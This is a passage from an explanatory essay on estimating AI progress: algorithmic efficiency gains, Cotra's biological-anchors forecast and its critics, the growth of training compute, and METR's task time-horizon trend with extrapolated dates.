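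This also makes good ideas hard to recognise on slow machines. If the fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers held for even smaller runs, they would cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be the better method. A run of that size would have taken a PDP-10 almost four months, so a researcher in 1976 with both designs would probably have chosen the wrong one. The exact crossing point is unreliable, because it lies a thousand times below the range that Gundlach and colleagues used for their fit. But Karpathy's miniature transformer did worse than LeCun's old design on digits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also cites an earlier study of speech in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes.

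Their own experiments support this. They trained small language models at two sizes to test several recent improvements. The improvements they had classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse, but roughly matched the older methods in the larger ones.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be another example. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so a researcher who tried the method on GPT-2 would reasonably have given up. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the method began to work on language models partly because ordinary training had made them good enough to succeed some of the time.

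### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest runs behind these curves used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend them by a factor of about 65,000. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes have a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent either way, while keeping the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Their share is therefore more reliable than the total itself, at least if the curves stay straight, which nobody has checked at large sizes.

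The test may also have been unfair to the LSTMs, because researchers have spent years finding the best settings for transformers and very little time doing the same for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. They mention that an older rule for adjusting weights looked unsuitable for transformers until somebody found settings that made it almost as good as the newer one.

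The gain of 3.7 from Chinchilla's balance holds only if developers had been following Kaplan's advice exactly. For a model with GPT-3's compute, that advice means training on about 100 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, so in that case at least, the mistake did less harm than the formula implies.

The total of 3,360 is also further from the older estimate than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues report a remaining gap of 6.5 times, but they compare their own total for eleven years with Ho and colleagues' total for nine. Halving every eight months for eleven years gives about 90,000, which is nearly 28 times as large as 3,360. Both gaps are well within the older estimate's margin of error.

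Sanderson and colleagues agree that transformers gain more at larger sizes. They estimate the transformer's gain at between 20 and 50 times, based on the original results on translating English into French. They credit improvements that work at any size far more than Gundlach and colleagues do, and in their tests these improvements together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. They conclude that restricting access to chips would slow AI progress without stopping it. Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow progress in methods too, because the most valuable methods need growing computing budgets to deliver their gains.

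Some of this disagreement comes from what each group counts. Sanderson and colleagues include FlashAttention, a way of calculating attention that moves less data in and out of a chip's memory. It speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so a comparison based on FLOP leaves out its benefit. Such a comparison also leaves out the speed the transformer gains by processing all the words of a passage at once, so its advantage over the LSTM on real chips is probably larger than a factor of 352.

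### Was the fast progress real?

The estimate of 22,000 has a more basic problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula behind it treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. If the laboratories with the best methods need less training text, their models will do well on little data, so the fitted formula will give data too little weight and attribute the improvement to the passing years.

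The exponent for the amount of text, β, shows some sign of this. Experiments that keep the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a number divided by β, so Whitfill roughly calculates that the estimate is nine times too high.

The correction divides the yearly rate of growth by nine, not the total gain, so if it held for the whole estimate, the gain would shrink from 22,000 to about 3. This is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 between an LSTM and a modern transformer even in tiny runs. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the laboratories with the best methods use the most data. In his simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could look like 16.5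 percent or 93 percent, depending on which kind of laboratory used more data.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Even so, he has raised his best guess, and now thinks the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. This estimate includes training after the main text-prediction stage, such as reinforcement learning, which his earlier study left out. The other estimates he collects for the main stage have central values between about 3 and 20 times a year, with error ranges from 1.1 to 300.

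Ho finds a rate of tenfold a year puzzling. It would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, and the two designs do not look that different. He thinks scale-dependent methods explain part of it, but he is cautious about how large a part because the experiments were so small. He discusses an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which implied a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

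His other explanation is better data. Millidge had argued that most of what researchers measure as progress in algorithms is really progress in choosing, cleaning and generating text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained models on combinations of seven published recipes for building a language model and seven public collections of text, dating from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on fairly easy questions, most of them multiple choice.

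With 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes gave about a 15-fold gain, based on their combined yearly rate, rather than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Gundlach and colleagues had allowed only a factor of three for data, based on a study that compared older collections of web text. The newest collections may well be better than those, though careful filtering may also select text that helps with multiple-choice questions.

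Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. A small model can store little of its training text, so clean text probably helps it more than it would help a large model. They also think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible. Without some of these changes, the numbers inside a large network grow out of control during training, or the chips run out of memory. Only large models fail in these ways, so tests on small models show almost none of this benefit.

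### What AI researchers thought

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023, the third in a series of similar surveys. It was answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, though not all of them received every question. One question asked for an estimate of how much less progress there would have been if, over the previous ten years, the field had had only half as much of one of five things: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms.

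Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. The differences were modest, which Grace and colleagues say counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. They also suspect that some respondents misread the question, because so many answered that the change would have made no difference or would have wiped out all the progress.

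The survey collected opinions about a decade that nobody can rerun to test them, and its five inputs are not independent. Funding and cheaper computing both increase compute, so a respondent who believed compute was the main cause of progress would have had to split the credit between two inputs.

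## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

The price of computing has fallen for so long that several people have used it to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, then forecast human-level AI for the date when somebody will be able to buy that much. Moravec used this method from 1976 onwards, and he was more accurate about hardware than about what robots would do with it. Later forecasters kept the method but disagreed about whether to measure how fast a brain works or how much computation it would take to train a machine to match one.

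### Kurzweil's 2029

Ray Kurzweil popularized forecasts based on the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

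Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of hardware. The $999 graphics card of 2025 that roughly met Moravec's target is about 180 times too slow for Kurzweil's, even on 16-bit numbers. Yet language models were passing five-minute Turing tests by 2025. A bet Kurzweil made in 2002 sets a harder test, in which judges interview each contestant for two hours, but he may still turn out to be right about the date.

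The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, compared three estimates in an article for the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technology. He put a top personal computer of 2007 at 10¹¹ operations a second and expected a 300-fold gain per decade at the same price. At that rate, personal computers would reach the average of Moravec's figures, 10¹³·⁵, in ten years and Kurzweil's figure, which Hall rounded to 10¹⁶, in about twenty. Minsky thought that existing computers were already fast enough.

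### Carlsmith's review

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods estimates the brain's computing speed from the number of signals passed between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, reaches Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ by assuming one FLOP per signal.

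Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had, and used physics to look for an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

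This conclusion assumes that somebody has the right software, which Carlsmith said might be very hard to create. One H100 chip runs at almost exactly his central estimate for the brain, but nobody has a program that would make it do everything a person can. If developers have to find that program by training, the date they find it depends more on the computation needed for training than on the speed of a brain.

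### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. She defined this as a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She did not know which biological process was the right comparison, so she used six estimates, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

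| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes by the age of 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10 |
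| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15 |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10 |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10 |

The evolution figure is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. The 10²¹ such animals alive at any time together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

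### One lifetime, and GPT-4

The lifetime anchor starts from Carlsmith's central figure. A person reaches 32 after about a billion seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second has by then performed

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about a third of the estimated 10²⁴ operations that a human brain performs by adulthood. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the brain estimate. GPT-4 could converse fluently, write short programs and pass many written exams, but it could not learn a new job over several months, as a person can, or run a long project by itself, and economic growth stayed about the same. So with the methods of the early 2020s, that much computation was not enough to match human abilities. It may still be enough with better methods, since every adult's mind developed using about that much.

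Cotra never expected 10²⁴ to be enough, and raised the figure about a thousandfold to 10²⁷, mainly because she thought neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, roughly a hundred times the 32-year lifetime she assumed, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. She also thought babies might be born with some knowledge from evolution, such as a rough sense of how objects behave, which a network would have to learn.

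Another reason came from Paul Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts. He found that the inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra called her choice of a factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

She then raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP, arguing that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP could produce something worth trillions of dollars, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, about what the most expensive training run of 2019 had used, and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because companies can pay only for opportunities they recognise, and in 2020 few had recognised what larger language models could do.

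### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65 percent of the weight between them. All three use the same formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

She assumed that the network would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, in case engineers design networks less well than evolution designed brains. She estimated from the proportions of existing networks that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, an exponent she based largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

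Cotra called the middle term, the seconds per example, the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change improved it. The result is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. The median length is 32 seconds for the short horizon, about nine hours for the medium and a year for the long.

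For the medium horizon, the median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to roughly 10¹⁴ examples of nine hours each, or about a hundred billion years of experience.

The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Evolution may have given people that ability by selecting good learners, and each test of a learner took a generation. Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. A model can imitate people who already plan well, or learn from human judges who approve of steps that help later. It can also build a long argument out of short steps, as recent reasoning models do. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon's length her biggest source of uncertainty.

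The genome anchor keeps the long wait for feedback but needs far fewer examples, because the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted this anchor because nobody knew how to build a network that performs millions of operations per parameter. She checked it using the mouse genome, which is about the same size as ours. Under this anchor, less than $3 million of training could produce a model that has about a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power and learns to master new video games as fast as a person. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models. Her neural network formula gave a cost of about $200 million, which would explain why they failed.

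### From FLOP to a date

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the assumptions Cotra used to turn these quantities into dates. The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Every two to three years, better methods halve the computation needed, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest country's annual output.

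Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, a run takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At Cotra's estimate of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, it would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. If the price of computing and the amount of computation needed both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls about a millionfold by 2045, to $300 billion. With 3 percent growth a year, 1 percent of American output in 2045 would be a little over $400 billion, so somebody could afford the run by then.

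Combining all the anchors gave an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Two years later, she brought this date forward by a decade. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, and Epoch AI lists her new median as 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. By 2026 she was working at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that her January forecasts about programming already seemed much too conservative.

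### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly everything a person can. Much of the essay consists of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec in 1988, just after he forecast human-level AI for about 2010.

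Yudkowsky's central argument is that brains and programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much a program needs. He compares computation with electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. To get a date from the brain's computation, a forecaster also has to know how efficient the program will be compared with a brain, and nobody can know that before finding the program.

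Across Cotra's anchors, the median estimates of training computation range from 10⁴ to 10¹⁷ times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a lifetime of thinking takes. They all use the same biological measurement, so almost all of the variation comes from assumptions about how machines learn.

He also thought Cotra's date was too late. If neural networks were going to take until the 2050s, so many researchers would be looking for a better approach that they would probably find one sooner.

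Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the approach as a way to set limits on the date rather than to pinpoint it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he explains that Cotra asked when brute-force training of a brain-sized model would become affordable, and that a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. On this view, the comparison with the brain doesn't have to describe how people will build AI, and the forecast is useful mainly because it makes transformative AI this century look likely. Karnofsky thought Cotra's estimates were more likely to be too late than too early.

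This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a limit on the date does not require the program to work like a brain. But if a crude method would probably work by 2052, and better methods are likely to be found before then, the best guess should be earlier than 2052. Karnofsky accepted the first half of this argument but kept his forecast close to Cotra's, partly because he preferred to err on the side of caution.

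Other critics doubted that the forecast set a limit. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions whether the network designs of 2022 would ever reach human-level intelligence, however large they became. Lin adds that rerunning evolution works only if someone can specify a set of designs that contains a good one and that a computer can search efficiently. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. One reply was that nobody will ever get near 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the omission matters only to people who expect AI very late.

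### The forecast in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander found that Cotra had been roughly right about the fall in hardware prices and the growth of spending, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much on data centres. But she had assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and Epoch estimates that the yearly gain since then has been about 200 percent, or threefold.

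The error came from relying mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and from assuming slower progress for a transformative model. Cotra assumed this because researchers could not work on such a model directly, as they could on a standard image test. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she encouraged readers to substitute their own figures. Alexander thinks AlexNet-level image recognition was too easy a task to use as a guide, because the simple improvements had already been made.

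Effective compute is compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, and it grows through cheaper hardware, higher spending and better methods. Alexander puts its actual growth at 10.7-fold a year and Cotra's forecast at 3.6-fold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.5-fold growth a year, so his figure for her forecast may include the rapid rise in spending she expected before then. He cites a calculation by John Crox, who put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson and got a date of 2030. Davidson's own median had been 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's because he allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

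Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. Alexander's main evidence that 2052 was wrong is that most forecasters he takes seriously now expect an earlier date, so he is judging one forecast by others. The threefold yearly gain is also less certain than it looks in his account, because Ho now favours about tenfold and Whitfill doubts the statistics behind such estimates.

Even so, the threefold figure allows a rough comparison with the anchors. The largest training runs now use around 10²⁶ FLOP. After six years of threefold gains, that is equivalent to about 700 times as much in 2020, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is seven times the median for the lifetime anchor, and no model has yet had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra was probably right to give this anchor only 5 percent. The short-horizon median is about 140 times higher than the 7 × 10²⁸ figure. If spending could keep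 growing fast enough to sustain a 10.7-fold annual increase, developers would reach that median around the end of 2028 and the medium-horizon median in 2032.

Cotra's horizon is how long a network waits for feedback in training, not how long a task it can do afterwards. Alexander considers the short horizon already ruled out because AI systems can now do tasks that take a person an hour or more and still are not human-level, but this does not follow from Cotra's definition. Language models get most of their training by predicting one token at a time, the shortest horizon of all, and what they learn this way helps them with much longer tasks. That is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although reinforcement learning on longer problems has also helped.

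Some of the other errors ran in the opposite direction. The discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power 0.8. For a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, their rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Cotra's formula, with the constant from her video game example, gives about a tenth as many. Correcting this would make her date a couple of years later at the rate of growth she assumed. But Llama 3.1 405B, which passes for a person about half the time, has less than a seven-hundredth of the parameters she assumed, so a model may not need to be as large as a brain to be very useful.

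### Wrong input or wrong method

Alexander concludes that Cotra had a good model with one bad input. He points out that the extreme anchors nearly cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one would hardly change her result. He also thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new approach to upset the calculation, since progress has come mostly from larger networks of the same kind. He thinks Yudkowsky was right that the date would be earlier than 2050, but for a different reason from the one Yudkowsky stressed.

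*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, criticises the Bio Anchors method. A chain of rough guesses can give a good answer if each is within a factor of two or so, because some errors cancel. Five such guesses typically produce a total error of less than a factor of five. But the person guessing must understand each quantity. The reply argues that nobody understood how nematodes' nervous systems bear on the computing power needed to train a network. It compares letting the extreme anchors cancel to an economist predicting ordinary growth by balancing a small chance of the Second Coming against a small chance of help from aliens, whose other estimates nobody should trust even if the average is sensible.

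The reply also argues that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from extra calculation when the model answers, which Cotra's forecast left out. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that this extra calculation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gives a single boost and does not change the long-term trend.

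One way to separate the two kinds of error is to see how far the date moves when each part of the calculation changes. Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, covers a factor of 10,000. In the neural network anchors this counts almost twice, because a larger network needs more computation per example and also more examples, so the training estimate varies by a factor of about 10⁷. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that is worth 18 years. At 10.7-fold, it is worth seven. Moving from the lowest anchor to the highest takes 33 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. (These figures ignore Cotra's limits on spending and on better methods.)

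The wrong input therefore caused most of the error in the date, as Alexander says. Cotra also allowed for enormous uncertainty about the anchors but treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers, although she was unsure of them. After the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said this made the forecast overconfident. If she had given those rates a realistic range, she would have found a much higher chance of an early date.

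But the same arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's point about the brain. The faster effective compute grows, the less the biological estimate matters, and Crox could move the date by thirteen years without changing any assumption about neurons, genomes or worms. The brain shows that a physical system can think on about 20 watts, and perhaps rules out the most pessimistic views, but forecasters can't learn from it how much computation their own methods will need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who praised Cotra's model, kept her calculation of how fast effective compute would grow but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of how much compute AGI would take.

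## Forecasts from the growth of compute

Like Kokotajlo, some other forecasters do without an estimate of the brain's computing power. They measure how fast training compute is growing, or how fast the length of tasks AI systems can do is increasing, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that matters. These forecasts are easier to check than Cotra's because forecasters can soon compare the trend with new systems. But they still have to explain why the trend should continue.

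### The growth of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If compute had doubled every two years, as Moore's law describes for the number of transistors on a chip, it would have grown only sevenfold. Specialised chips explained part of the increase, but OpenAI credited most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

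OpenAI based this estimate on 15 systems. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952 and found three trends.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary size | 5.7 | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Very large, built by big companies | 9.9 | 2.3-fold |

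In late 2015 companies began training some systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems. OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups, which made growth look faster than it was in either. Sevilla and colleagues chose the systems in the large group partly by intuition and had only 16 of them, so the rate in the bottom row is uncertain. The other two yearly rates match those MIT FutureTech gives for investment, which is further evidence that MIT FutureTech's figures actually describe training compute.

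Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated in November 2026). The cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which is consistent with the growth in compute. Most of that growth therefore comes from spending.

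### The slowdown that CSET expected

Many people doubted that the trend of 2018 could last. Within two months, Ryan Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a fuller case at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They expected a slowdown because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs caused congestion among processors that engineers found hard to manage. They thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the old pace.

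They also suspected that the slowdown had already begun, and there was some evidence for this. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about one and a half times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate of growth could not continue. If compute had gone on doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, which was released that month and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 50,000 times less. At MIT FutureTech's price for rented H100s, the projected run would have cost $25 trillion, most of a year's US economic output.

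They were less successful in predicting what would replace it. They expected AI researchers to shift partly from ever larger runs to better algorithms and more specialised systems, and gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a possible example. Instead, compute grew 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or about 4.3-fold a year. Companies were willing to pay far more than most people in 2022 thought likely. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and called that sum a distant limit. Epoch AI now reports that yearly investment in AI alone is approaching it.

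### METR's time horizon

Training compute is an input, so its growth does not show when AI will gain any particular ability. Benchmark scores are not much more useful for this, because a score of 80 percent on one test has no obvious meaning outside that test. METR measures ability in a unit people can interpret, the time a skilled person needs for a task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

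*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50 percent time horizon. If *b* is 1, the system has an 80 percent chance on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

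METR puts the 50 percent horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or a doubling about every five months. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its test set had too few longer tasks to measure it reliably.

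The numbers are less exact than they look. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes after using a larger set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Neither change affects a forecast much. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the recent pace.

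The shape of the curve may be a bigger problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. AI systems therefore need to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

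This makes the recent gains more impressive. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to the 39 minutes of the reasoning model o1 fell within the easy stretch and took 21 months. The rise from there to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes was entirely outside it and took less than a year. (METR measured o1 with its older set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.)

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a computer can check. The people whose times METR used for comparison had no more background than the AI system did, so METR compares them with new employees or freelancers. An experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. AI systems also do much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work instead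 of running an automatic test.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, which is hard to train by reinforcement learning because no program can check the answer.

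### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the longest task it has an even chance of completing starts at 16 hours, that length has to grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 14 months.

The answer depends mainly on the doubling time, and estimates differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper introducing the method, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update gave 196 days for the whole period and 89 days for models released since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. Dates in the table are calculated from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

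| Doubling time | Basis | Months from 16 to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 10 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2026 | 14 | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 22 | January 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original paper | 24 | March 2028 |

All these dates could be too late, since 16 hours was only a lower limit. An example forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a much later date. It started from o1's 39 minutes and used a doubling time of 218 days, which put the month-long task 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029. The paper notes that long-range forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting point.

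The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, uses the same trend to forecast when AI will be able to take over the programming at an AI company. Its forecasters choose a horizon long enough for this, usually at 80 percent reliability, and work out when the trend will reach it. They then allow for AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that by March 2027 can do software tasks that take people years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated the trend's current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

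The group also thinks the doubling time may shrink. Someone who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills needed for a two-year one, whereas going from a one-hour task to a one-day task takes many new skills. Steady doubling would never produce a system that could complete a task of any length, because such a system would have an infinite horizon.

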